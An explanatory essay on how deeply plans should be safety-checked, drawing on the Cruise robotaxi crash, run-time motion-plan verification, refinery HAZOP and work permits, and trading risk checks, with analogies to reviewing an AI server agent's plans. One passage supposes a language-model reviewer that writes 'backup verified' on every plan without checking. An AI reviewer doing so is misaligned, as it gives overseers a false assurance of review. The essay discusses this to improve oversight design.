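Robotaxis assess situations while driving on public streets. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made a serious assessment error in San Francisco. It ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman suggests assuming that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

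The pedestrian, crossing against the signal, had passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's own impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking at once would have avoided contact |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
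| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest, about six metres further on |

Pulling over after a collision is a plan template that makes sense in many cases. A car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about stranded robotaxis. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's shorter account, suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, although the investigators' report doesn't confirm it.

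An ISO 26262 analysis might have missed the hazard because that standard deals with malfunctions, and the investigators found no hardware or software failure. They found functions that were not good enough for the situation. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings.

STPA would have had a better chance of catching this hazard. Its second question is when the presence of a command leads to a hazard, and for "pull over after a collision" a fairly obvious answer is when somebody is under the car. The design-time team didn't need to foresee the chain of events involving the Nissan, which Cruise staff later called an "insane hypothetical", because a person can end up under a car in many ways and pulling over is dangerous in all of them.

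The template did have a condition: the software was supposed to pull over after a side impact, but it misread a frontal impact as a side impact. This error resembles the false touchdown signal on the Mars Polar Lander. A thorough team would have asked what happens if the collision detector is wrong, and might have required the car to stay where it was unless it had other evidence that nobody was underneath.

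A per-plan check at 1.78 seconds could have stopped the manoeuvre, but only with better information than the planner had. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, so a simulation of the pull-over based on the software's own model of the street would have shown nobody in the way. A ReSonAte-style calculation would also have missed the pedestrian, however accurate its formula.

There was plenty of other evidence. The software had last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and it had braked because the unidentified object ahead might be a person. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A check that required a current location for the person last detected in front of the car would have found none, and it could have rejected the plan for that reason alone. Such a check must treat missing information as a hazard, not as evidence that the road is clear.

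A human reviewer might have been better still. Remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and they could see the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hear the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over, having waited only 0.05 seconds. If it had waited about three seconds longer, a person would have been connected. That person would have needed some time to understand the scene, but a stationary car can usually wait. Whether they would have judged it correctly is less certain, because twenty minutes later Cruise classified the crash as minor based on information from the same remote centre.

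Execution monitoring finally stopped the car. The software detected the slipping wheel without identifying its cause. The detection probably prevented a much longer dragging, since the manoeuvre could have continued for about 30 metres.

The events before the impact are another reason not to rely too heavily on run-time assessment. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into the lane. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk, and dynamic risk assessment is meant to relax cautious rules of this kind. Relaxing them improves performance by reducing a safety margin that the car needs when its model of the situation is wrong or incomplete.

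Cruise fixed the problem by changing the template. It recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) dates the filing to 2 November, while NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, dates it to 7 November. According to NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as trying to pull over in certain cases when the car should have stayed still. Koopman would go further and have the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. He also wants the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath the car, to be unambiguous before it moves. This would block traffic more often, which he considers justified.

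## Proving a planned movement safe before it starts

A proof shows that a planned movement cannot lead to a collision as long as certain stated assumptions hold. It gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a bow-tie calculation gives a rate, such as 0.04 collisions a minute, and somebody has to decide whether that is low enough. The proof doesn't require an estimate of how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, because it covers both possibilities. If one of its assumptions fails, however, it no longer guarantees anything.

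In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that engineers can't do this work in advance because all traffic situations differ, and there would be too many to verify even after grouping similar ones. So they use a very pure form of per-plan analysis, verifying each trajectory (a path with a time attached to every point) several times a second while the car is driving.

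### Online verification of trajectories

The car has an ordinary motion planner, which assumes that other road users will do whatever is most likely. A separate program then checks the planner's intended trajectory. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The program computes every position that each nearby road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
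2. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those positions.
3. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, by braking or swerving, that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If this works, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe one attached. If not, the car carries on with the last trajectory that the program verified, including its fail-safe ending.

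Usually the program verifies a new trajectory before the fail-safe part of the old one begins, so the car never has to use it.

The possible positions in step 1 spread out quickly. If speed limits are ignored, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² could be anywhere within a 5-metre stretch after one second, and within a 20-metre stretch after two. In dense traffic these stretches soon fill the road, and a program that required a clear path for the whole journey would reject nearly every plan. The fail-safe trajectory solves this problem because the intended trajectory only has to be safe for a short time, after which the car needs just one safe trajectory to switch to.

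The proof that the car stays safe is also by induction. The base case is the car at a standstill. Whenever the car is following a verified trajectory, either the program verifies the next one or the car finishes the current one, so it is always on a verified trajectory. The server team's induction depended on writing down in advance which states are safe, whereas this program works that out in each cycle.

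Much of the calculation comes down to following distance. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car behind, Pek and Althoff require a gap of

d = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ

where v and a are the speed and maximum braking of the car behind, v_b and a_b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the reaction time. Their experiments used 4 m/s² for their own car, 5 m/s² for other vehicles and 0.3 seconds. With both vehicles at 50 km/h, the gap is 24.1 − 19.3 + 4.2, or about 9 metres. If the vehicle ahead can actually brake at 8 m/s², the car needs about 16 metres, and a proof based on 9 is worthless.

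### Computing times and test drives

In recorded city traffic, Pek and Althoff's program took an average of 20.1 milliseconds to make the prediction and 16.1 milliseconds to run the fail-safe planner. A car at 50 km/h travels half a metre in the combined 36.2 milliseconds.

They also ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. For one of them, they wrote a malicious planner that chose speeds and swerved from side to side at random. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the foam car. In other experiments, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked, or a foam pedestrian was given simulated movements as if crossing the road. The BMW avoided a collision every time, although the situations were simple and staged.

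For ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives with a human at the wheel on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. They report on the drive with the most interventions. The program made 6,157 checks and failed to verify the trajectory in 101 of them. Pek and Althoff went through these by hand:

| Reason for not verifying | Cases | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
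| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Surroundings too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Program didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed to find an existing trajectory | 14 | False alarm |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

Of the 101 alarms, 54 were false, though these made up less than 1% of all checks. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The most common false alarm came from a rule missing from the model, so the program predicted that oncoming vehicles would turn across the car's path. Passing a dangerous trajectory would be a worse error than a false alarm, but Pek and Althoff give no figure for it.

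The best-known version of the method comes from a 2020 study by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a summary by their university, TUM, the software calculates possible traffic movements three to six seconds ahead. It is fast because it uses simplified models of cars and pedestrians that can move more freely than real ones. The calculated positions therefore include everywhere a real pedestrian could be, plus some places none could reach. The team tested the software in simulations based on recorded Munich traffic, and Althoff reports that it prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

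### Funnel libraries

In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) prove most of what is needed for safety before the robot moves. They start with a small set of manoeuvres, such as "bend left" or "fly straight", that serve as plan templates. For each one they compute a funnel, a region around the planned path that the robot is sure to stay inside as long as wind and modelling errors stay within stated limits.

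The funnel at time t contains every state x for which V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t). V is a function that grows as the robot strays from the path, and ρ is a limit that may change with time. If V grows more slowly than ρ everywhere on the edge of the funnel, even in the worst permitted wind, the robot can't get out. A computer verifies this condition by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which shows that they are never negative. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1.

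Computing each funnel took 5 to 10 minutes for a simple model of a ground vehicle, 20 to 25 minutes for a quadrotor drone and about an hour for a manoeuvre of a small aeroplane. During operation, the planner only has to choose a funnel that misses all the obstacles. For the ground vehicle, it could do this about 50 times a second, even when it had to check all 20 funnels.

The planner may run one funnel after another if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second. Suppose a warehouse cart has two invented funnels, with offsets measured sideways from the planned line:

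| Funnel | Inlet | Largest offset on the way | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend left | ±10 cm, 0.9–1.1 m/s | 20 cm | ±15 cm, 0.95–1.2 m/s |
| Go straight | ±20 cm, 0.8–1.3 m/s | 25 cm | ±10 cm, 0.9–1.1 m/s |

The cart can go straight after bending left, because 15 cm is within 20 cm and the outlet speeds are within the inlet speeds. It can also bend left after going straight, so it can alternate between the two indefinitely. If the bend could end at 1.4 m/s, no proof would cover going straight afterwards, although the cart might well be fine at that speed.

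Suppose a crate is 50 cm to the right of the line for "go straight", and the cart extends 30 cm to each side of its centre. The cart's right side might reach 25 + 30 = 55 cm from the line and hit the crate. The planner can move the whole funnel 10 cm to the left, because the cart drives the same way everywhere on a level floor. The crate is then 60 cm from the new line. If the cart is currently 5 cm to the right of the old line, it is 15 cm from the new one and still inside the inlet. The planner can't shift the speeds this way, because the cart behaves differently at different speeds.

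Majumdar and Tedrake tested their method on a 77-gram aeroplane. In 30 flights of one manoeuvre, it stayed inside the computed funnel every time. They then built 15 obstacle courses and gave the planner the obstacle positions only after launch. The aeroplane got through 14. On the other, it clipped a pole during a manoeuvre that exceeded the limits of its control surfaces. The researchers had left those limits out of the funnel computation to save time. Because the room was small, the planner used only one funnel per flight, so the obstacle flights tested choosing and shifting funnels but not chaining them.

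### Checking the model with ModelPlex

In the case of the clipped pole, the proof was correct, but the aeroplane it described differed from the real one. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note in *ModelPlex* that every model deviates from the real world in some way, and that a proof applies only if the real system fits the model. Their method derives a run-time check from the offline proof. The check compares the system's state before and after each step, and fails if the model doesn't allow that change.

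*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) contains a small example with a car whose controller sets its velocity. The check on the controller is

p⁺ = p and p + T·v⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

where p is the position before the decision, and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ are the position, velocity and clock reading after it. The controller must leave the position unchanged, reset the clock and choose a velocity that keeps the position above zero for the next T seconds. If the car is 5 metres from a wall at zero and T is half a second, driving towards the wall at 8 m/s passes, since 5 − 4 = 1. At 12 m/s it fails, since 5 − 6 = −1. The check uses only these values, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

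*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex to the older Simplex design, in which a monitor guards an unverified controller. ModelPlex monitors come with their own proof, and they check whether both the controller and the physical world are following the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends this to systems that can observe only part of their own state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carry the proof through to the program that runs on the robot. Safety then depends only on how faithful the model of the physical environment is, and monitors check this during operation.

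A check on the surroundings fails after the world has already stopped matching the model. The system can then switch to a fallback, but if engineers proved the fallback safe in the same model, that proof may no longer apply either.

A neural certificate is a learned function that guarantees that a controller is safe if the function meets certain conditions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies these conditions during operation, and only for the region the system could reach within a short look-ahead. The paper's case study is a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

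### Can proofs replace design-time analysis?

Supporters of per-plan proof can argue strongly that design-time hazard analysis is no longer needed. Pek and Althoff's car stayed safe with a malicious planner, so engineers don't have to study what a planner might propose. The planner could even be a language model. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions by reachability analysis, which computes all the states a vehicle could get into, and prepares fail-safe solutions in parallel. The proof also starts from the actual situation on the road, even if no design team would have imagined it.

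These safety proofs depend on the model being right. The following-distance formula assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s². If an icy road allows only 1 m/s², the braking distance from 50 km/h grows from 24 metres to 97. A monitor that compares the actual braking with the model can detect the difference only once the car has begun to brake, so somebody has to consider ice beforehand.

The assumptions about other people are weaker still. In their experiments, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk, so a child running after a ball would leave the predicted area within a second or so. Their prediction can adjust once a road user misbehaves, but by then the car may have lost the time it needed. They promise only that if there is a collision, they can show that somebody else broke the traffic rules, which helps a manufacturer in court more than it protects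 a pedestrian.

The program also has to detect the child. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) covers planning for road users hidden behind other objects. Its guarantee assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that the computed positions include all the real ones. Majumdar and Tedrake concede that a perception system can miss an obstacle, and that safety can then be shown only with some probability, which makes the proof a risk estimate again. The Cruise robotaxi could even have proved the pull-over safe, because the pedestrian was missing from its model.

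Finally, a fail-safe action has to exist. A car can usually stop, but Majumdar and Tedrake's aeroplane could not, so its fallback was to switch off the propeller and glide, usually into a safety net before it hit anything. Such nets are rare outside laboratories. They found a better solution for a simulated quadrotor by working out how large and how close together obstacles can be if the planner is always to find a safe funnel. This is itself a design-time analysis of the environment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise requires a safe controller simple enough to verify before a system can hand control to it.

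The supporter is therefore right that nobody has to list every traffic situation. Engineers need a much shorter list of assumptions, such as top speeds, braking limits, traffic rules and fallbacks. This saves a lot of work, because one top speed for pedestrians serves every street in a city. But choosing these assumptions and asking how they could be wrong is hazard analysis, and engineers have to do it before the first drive. Omissions at this stage caused both the false alarms over right of way and the clipped pole.

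### Plans without equations of motion

The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do. For the server agent, nobody has such a statement beyond a few facts about disks and databases, and the reliability of a low-compute check of a plan depends on how complete and accurate that list of facts is.

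Plans are easier to check for vehicles than for software because physics limits how much can change around a vehicle in a short time. A pedestrian 100 metres away can't reach the car within the next second, so the program can ignore her. It can also safely overestimate how freely everyone nearby can move and still find a way through. Software has no such limit, and deleting one database can stop a program on another continent almost at once. A reviewer of server plans who assumed that any program might depend on server A would have to refuse every plan that touches it.

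Chaining steps is also harder in the migration plan than in robot motion. Once a computer has checked every ordered pair of manoeuvres offline, a chain of permitted pairs is sound at any length, because the outlet of a funnel describes everything about the robot's state that matters to the next manoeuvre. In the migration plan, steps 2 and 10 conflict over the backup, which none of the steps between them involves. For pairwise checks to catch the conflict, the outlet of each of those steps would have to include where the backup is, along with any other fact that a later step might need.

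The agent doesn't have a reliable fail-safe action either. Stopping the migration is harmless before step 4 but not while the website is read-only, and after step 10 there may be nothing to go back to.

The idea behind ModelPlex is probably the easiest to transfer. If the reviewer's model includes the assumption that only the website connects to server A, a program can compare that assumption with the actual connections just before step 9. On the 30th of September, this check might detect the billing program reading from the server, but on the 12th it would find no unexpected connection and the deletion would go ahead.

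## Depth of analysis in process plants: HAZOP, job safety analysis and work permits

A refinery uses both kinds of analysis on the same equipment, and a third kind that falls between them. Before construction, a team spends weeks studying the design in a HAZOP. Later, supervisors and maintenance workers do a job safety analysis for each recurring job, such as replacing a pump seal. On the day of the job, an operator checks the actual pump before issuing a work permit that lets the crew open it.

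The three analyses differ most in depth and in the expertise of the people who do them. A HAZOP team that includes a chemist and a control engineer may trace a faulty valve through five events to an explosion, while a worker filling in a card beside the pump has a few minutes and no one to consult.

In a hypothetical plant, a pump moves hexane, a flammable solvent, from a storage tank to a hot reactor. The reactor runs at 3 bar above atmospheric pressure, about 150 times what the tank can withstand.

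### One row of a HAZOP

A HAZOP team calls each section of the plant a node and first states its intention, meaning what the section is supposed to do. It then applies the guide words to parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature, and records the results in a table. Here is one row in full:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Pipe from the tank through the pump to the reactor |
| Intention | Move 10 m³ of hexane an hour to the reactor at 20 °C |
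| Parameter and guide word | Flow, "reverse" |
| Deviation | Liquid flows from the reactor back to the tank |
| Cause | The pump stops while the reactor is under pressure |
| Consequences | Hot liquid and gas enter the tank, the pressure splits it, and hexane escapes and may catch fire |
| Safeguard | A non-return valve after the pump |
| Action | The control engineer adds a valve that closes automatically when the pump stops |

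The last two entries take the most experience. A non-return valve lets liquid through in one direction only, and a newcomer might accept it as sufficient. A maintenance engineer would know that these valves stick and leak, and that nobody notices because the valves aren't needed until the pump stops.

This depth takes time. As an illustration, if a node has a dozen sensible deviations and the team spends ten minutes on each, the node takes two hours. A plant with 80 such nodes would need 160 hours of meetings, or about 27 days at six hours a day. With six people in the room, that is 960 person-hours, or one per deviation.

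The method also gives the team more than one chance to find the same hazard. If nobody thinks of reverse flow in the pipe, somebody may still find it by asking what could cause "more pressure" in the tank. According to Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, HAZOP applies at every stage from discovery to decommissioning, so a company can repeat it, for example after changing equipment.

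### A job safety analysis for the same pump

A few years later the pump's seal wears out. In a job safety analysis, a supervisor and some of the people who do the work break the job into steps and ask what could hurt somebody at each one. For the seal, the result might be:

| Step | Hazard | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the pump | Somebody restarts it, or liquid enters from either side | Lock off the motor; close and lock the valves on both sides |
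| Drain it | Hexane vapour catches fire | Drain into a closed container, with no welding nearby |
| Remove the motor | A 90 kg load falls | Use a hoist |
| Open the casing and change the seal | Trapped liquid sprays out | Loosen the far bolts first; wear a face shield |
| Refit the motor | The new seal leaks | Test with nitrogen before letting hexane in |

A HAZOP team would hardly mention the weight of the motor, since the motor isn't moved in normal operation. The job safety analysis notes that "liquid enters from either side" but doesn't cover how hot that liquid is or what is pushing it.

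Companies often use one such analysis for every seal change on every similar pump, in which case it corresponds to the analysis of a plan template. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists a similar document, the safe work method statement, which records the steps of a job and their risks.

This middle layer does not have to be shallow. *HAZOP* (Rausand, 2005) treats the procedure HAZOP as a separate type, alongside the process HAZOP. A team could apply guide words to "close and lock the valves on both sides" and ask what happens if the crew closes only one valve, or closes them after draining the pump. This would take an afternoon instead of half an hour, but the company could use the result for years.

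### The permit to work

A permit to work authorises one job, at one place, for a limited time. For the seal, it would go roughly like this:

1. The maintenance supervisor asks for a permit and names the job and the pump.
2. Operators stop the pump, lock off the motor, close and lock the valves, and drain the hexane. A second person checks the isolation independently.
3. An operator tests the air around the pump for flammable vapour.
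4. The operator and the supervisor walk to the pump together, agree on the precautions and sign the permit.
5. The crew works until the job is done or the permit expires. For high-risk work, the IChemE Safety Centre gives a limit of 12 hours or the end of the shift. If the job is unfinished, nobody may continue until an operator has reissued the permit.
6. The supervisor hands the pump back. The operator inspects it, has the locks removed and closes the permit.

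*Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250), from the British safety regulator HSE, offers principles against which a company can compare its own system. It is also meant to harmonise terminology, because maintenance workers move between sites and the same word may mean different things at different refineries.

Permits also help keep jobs from interfering with each other, which they failed to do on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* adds that issuing a permit doesn't by itself make a job safe, and that a permit doesn't replace a thorough risk assessment, though it can bring one "to life" where the work happens.

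For example, suppose the operator finds hexane vapour at the pump an hour after draining it. The crew closed the valves, as the job safety analysis required, but one evidently leaks. If it is the tank-side valve, the crew faces cold hexane at low pressure. If it is the reactor-side valve, the HAZOP row shows that hot liquid at 3 bar may be behind it. The operator would have good reason to refuse the permit until someone fits a blind, a solid metal plate, in the pipe.

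| Document | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Hot liquid can flow back from the reactor | How people take the pump apart |
| Job safety analysis | The motor is heavy and liquid may be trapped | Whether the valves hold today |
| Permit | A valve leaks today, and a welder is working next door | Why a leak on one side is worse than on the other |

No single document gives the operator enough information to decide. Many operators would know about the reactor from experience, but a new operator would have to look it up, and the HAZOP report may be in an office on the other side of the site.

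### How many hazards a HAZOP team finds

The quality of a HAZOP is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the plant's hazards to compare its findings with. Caseley, Guerra and Froom (2006) call identifying hazards one of the most challenging tasks in safety engineering and discuss comparing one set of identified hazards with another.

Such a comparison can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, the total is 30/0.6 = 50. Together the teams found 46, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for anyone to find, because both teams then tend to miss the same ones.

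Comparing HAZOPs from plants built to the same design is close to a natural experiment. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019) did this for two processes that companies ran at several sites each. (HAZOP is one type of process hazard analysis, or PHA.) A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's HAZOP as in every site's.

This result says something about the error rate of a single team. If there are three sites and each team finds any given hazard with probability p, independently of the others, then

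3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.63. Each team would miss more than a third of the hazards, and all three would miss about 5%. With five sites, p comes out at about 0.60.

This calculation is rough because some hazards are harder to find than others. The same result could arise if half the recorded hazards were obvious to every team and each of the others was found by only one. In that case, there may be many more that no team found. Some of the differences may also be harmless, since the teams used the method in different ways and disagreed about how likely or serious the consequences were. Still, a company that relies on one team's HAZOP should probably expect that team to miss some hazards.

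Missed hazards lead to accidents. According to *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, the US Minerals Management Service looked at 1,443 incidents and found that hazard identification was a contributing factor in 13% of them, or about 190. This figure doesn't show what share of hazards analysts find, because many of the other incidents may have involved hazards that somebody had identified but failed to control, and hazards that haven't yet caused an incident don't appear in the data.

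The timing of a HAZOP also affects its quality. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP Failure*, describes companies that, under time pressure, hold the HAZOP too early, when the drawings are at an early revision and nobody has settled how the controls will work. The meeting then turns into a design review. Even if the leader prevents that, the team may base its causes and consequences on wrong assumptions about how the plant will operate. The same could easily happen to the server company if its team studied the 40 actions while programmers were still changing what those actions do.

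### The trial of "Take 5" cards

The shallowest review in common use is a card, often called a "Take 5" in Australia, that a worker fills in just before starting a task. The Queensland Government's *Take Five Risk Assessment* (2020), for example, has the headings stop, think, look for hazards, plan and proceed. Its first questions include whether the worker has the necessary permits and whether a job hazard analysis or work instruction exists for the task, so filling in the card is partly a check that somebody has done a deeper analysis.

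Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested such cards at an Australian construction project with about 80 workers, of whom 30 to 40 were present on any day. The front of each card had 11 boxes to tick, and the back had six empty rows for hazards and controls. After three months of observation, site managers first enforced the cards, then made them optional, then banned them, then made them optional again:

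| Phase | Cards completed |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | about 100 a month |
| Enforced | 101 a day |
| Optional | 8.7 a day |
| Banned | none reported |
| Optional again | 11.0 a day |

At five minutes a card, the enforced phase took more than eight hours of working time a day, about one worker's full shift. Some people needed much longer, including an older worker who took 30 minutes over a card, with interruptions, while others waited for him.

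A researcher visited the site regularly, talked to the workers and counted signs of heedfulness, such as checking equipment or adapting to the surroundings. Havinga and colleagues found no evidence that the cards improved work planning, made workers more heedful, or helped workers or managers learn about hazards.

The way workers filled in the cards largely explains this. They usually did it in advance, several at a time. A truck driver completed all three of his daily cards before starting work, one man had a whole booklet already filled in, and the researcher saw cards with future dates lying in the canteen. A few workers instead wrote the card to match a job they had just finished.

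Many workers still defended the cards, but only as useful to other people. Experienced workers thought the cards helped beginners, although they hadn't learned that way themselves. Others thought the cards made sense for dangerous work, such as work at heights, but workers doing dangerous work at the time didn't find them helpful either.

The trial covered one site, with far too few workers to show a difference in accidents, so it measured only the ways the cards might prevent accidents. The researcher presumably knew which phase was under way, which could have influenced the counts. The phases were too short to test whether the cards teach people anything over several years, so the conclusion about education depends more on interviews and what the researchers had seen at other sites.

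Most importantly, the ban covered only the cards, so workers could still look around before they started, and many surely did. The trial is good evidence that a general form adds little to what a competent worker already does, but it doesn't show that looking for the day's hazards is useless.

Havinga and colleagues call the cards "safety clutter", meaning work done in the name of safety that doesn't make anyone safer. *Decluttering Safety*, an Australian position paper, points out that construction had 9% of the country's workers but 23% of its work-related deaths in 2023, despite decades of safety management. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because construction is dangerous work and might have had even more deaths without the paperwork.

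### The release at PEMEX Deer Park

A permit is a more serious check than a card because a second person has to sign it and somebody has to test the equipment. It can still fail, as a fatal accident at a Texas refinery on 10 October 2024 shows. The account below follows *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

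The refinery had two identical units side by side that separated hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas, from a liquid. One unit, ARU6, was shut down for maintenance while the other, ARU7, was running. At 8:18 a.m. an operator issued a contractor's crew a permit to remove 15 blinds from ARU6.

Thirteen of the blinds were in pipes that posed no risk of toxic gas. The operator showed the crew that these pipes had no pressure in them by opening drain valves, checking gauges and testing the air. The other two blinds were in pipes for acid gas, which is about 90% hydrogen sulfide. The operator didn't check those pipes because he expected to be there when the crew opened them. The permit stated "Ops present for each break", but the foreman thought this applied only to the first pipe of the morning.

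In the afternoon, two workers went to remove one of the last two blinds, with no operator present. They found two identical pipes 1.5 metres apart. An operator had hung the tag for the correct pipe on a railing above it, where the workers didn't see it. The other, the live ARU7 pipe, had a locking device of the kind they had learned to look for elsewhere in the refinery, so they began to unbolt it, and it burst open at 4:23.

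The release totalled about 12 tonnes of gas and killed one of the two workers. The gas drifted into the neighbouring Sulfur Unit, where many contractors were doing maintenance, and killed a man about 75 metres from the pipe. Thirteen other contractors went to medical facilities.

The permit had several weaknesses:

- **Scope.** The refinery's own procedure allowed several jobs on one permit only if their hazards and safeguards were the same. The CSB concludes that a separate permit for the acid gas pipes would have led to another joint inspection, and that an operator would probably have been there to identify the right pipe.
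- **Neighbouring work.** A ticked box on the permit indicated that somebody had reviewed conflicting work nearby, but nobody had filled in the form for that review. An operator told investigators: "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it".
- **Context.** The crew had spent at least ten days in the Sulfur Unit, where every pipe was by then empty. They thought the new job was part of the same shutdown. The foreman knew that it wasn't, but the workers didn't.

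Permit expiry would not have helped, because the job had started only eight hours before the pipe burst, within the 12 hours that the IChemE Safety Centre mentions. But the operator had changed in the meantime, when the first operator's shift ended at about 3:30.

The accident also shows the limits of any analysis that ends with approval. The permit was for ARU6, and opening the ARU6 pipe would not have caused a release, but the crew opened a different pipe, which nobody had approved. The server agent could make the same kind of mistake by carrying out a sound plan on the wrong server because two names look alike. A hold point, where work stops until a named person has confirmed the next step, is closer to execution monitoring. Software can enforce a hold point more reliably than a line on a form can, because an agent that lacks the password for the next step can't proceed even if it misreads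 the instruction to wait.

The attempt to stop the release also involved reverse flow, a deviation that HAZOP teams routinely ask about. After 26 minutes, a control room operator closed a valve upstream of the leak. Gas then flowed back through open valves from the equipment downstream, and it kept escaping until emergency workers reassembled the joint, nearly an hour after the release began.

### Are short reviews a ritual?

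A critic of per-task reviews could argue that people who review many similar tasks soon stop looking for hazards, and that the form mainly protects the company after an accident. The critic can point to the construction workers, who filled in their cards in the canteen, and to the refinery's operators, who ticked a box for a review that nobody had done. Havinga and colleagues would largely agree about the cards, which they suggest persist because they reduce anxiety and provide a record that can deflect blame.

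The best reply is that some facts can't be known until the day of the job. The refinery's maintenance procedure already warned in general terms that gas from a large leak could drift downwind and affect neighbouring units. But no HAZOP team could have known that dozens of contractors would be working in the Sulfur Unit that Thursday, with the wind blowing towards them. Someone filling in the missing form could have postponed the job until the contractors had finished or fewer were on site.

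The reply is right that a review is needed on the day, but it doesn't show that the usual forms meet that need. Whether a question meets it seems to depend on what the reviewer has to do to answer. A worker can answer "Do I have appropriate PPE?" (protective equipment) from memory, days in advance, but an operator has to take a detector to the pump to get a gas test result. The box for neighbouring work was meant to require a similar check, but the operators had no instructions on how to do the review and could tick the box without leaving their desks.

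HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists further ways in which permits fail, such as wrong information about the job, crews not following the permit's terms, and unauthorised people issuing or signing permits. None of this shows how often permits work, because when a refinery refuses a permit after a bad gas test, there is no accident for an investigator to write about. The evidence on permits is therefore weaker than that on Take 5 cards, which at least includes a comparison with and without the cards.

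A language model that reviews 5,000 plans a day for the server agent can easily produce the equivalent of a pre-filled card. It could write "backup verified" on every plan that contains a backup step, and it would usually be right. For the migration, the company could require the approval to include the results of two queries, one for the location of the backup and one for the programs connected to server A, and to state when the reviewer ran them.

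## Latency of risk checks on orders in electronic trading

Running those two queries might delay the migration by a few seconds, which hardly matters for a job that takes hours. In electronic trading, a program checks every order before it reaches the market, and a delay of a few millionths of a second can decide who gets the trade. Electronic trading is therefore probably the best field for seeing how fast a review of single proposals can be.

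### Latency and throughput

Latency is the wait for a verdict on one item, while throughput is the number of items that get a verdict in a given time. Suppose the server company's reviewers need ten minutes for each plan. With 35 of them at work around the clock, the company can review all 5,000 plans a day. Another 35 would double the throughput, but each plan would still take ten minutes.

Low throughput can also cause high latency, because a queue forms. If a program can check 1,000 orders a second and 1,500 a second arrive for ten seconds, 5,000 orders are waiting at the end. The last of them waits five seconds, although its own check takes a thousandth of a second.

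Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how much latency matters to traders. They studied races, which start when public news makes an offer on the exchange out of date. If the price of a related future jumps in Chicago, for example, fast traders in London try to accept old offers before their owners can cancel them. For nine weeks in 2015, they used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include the failed attempts, because ordinary market data show only who won.

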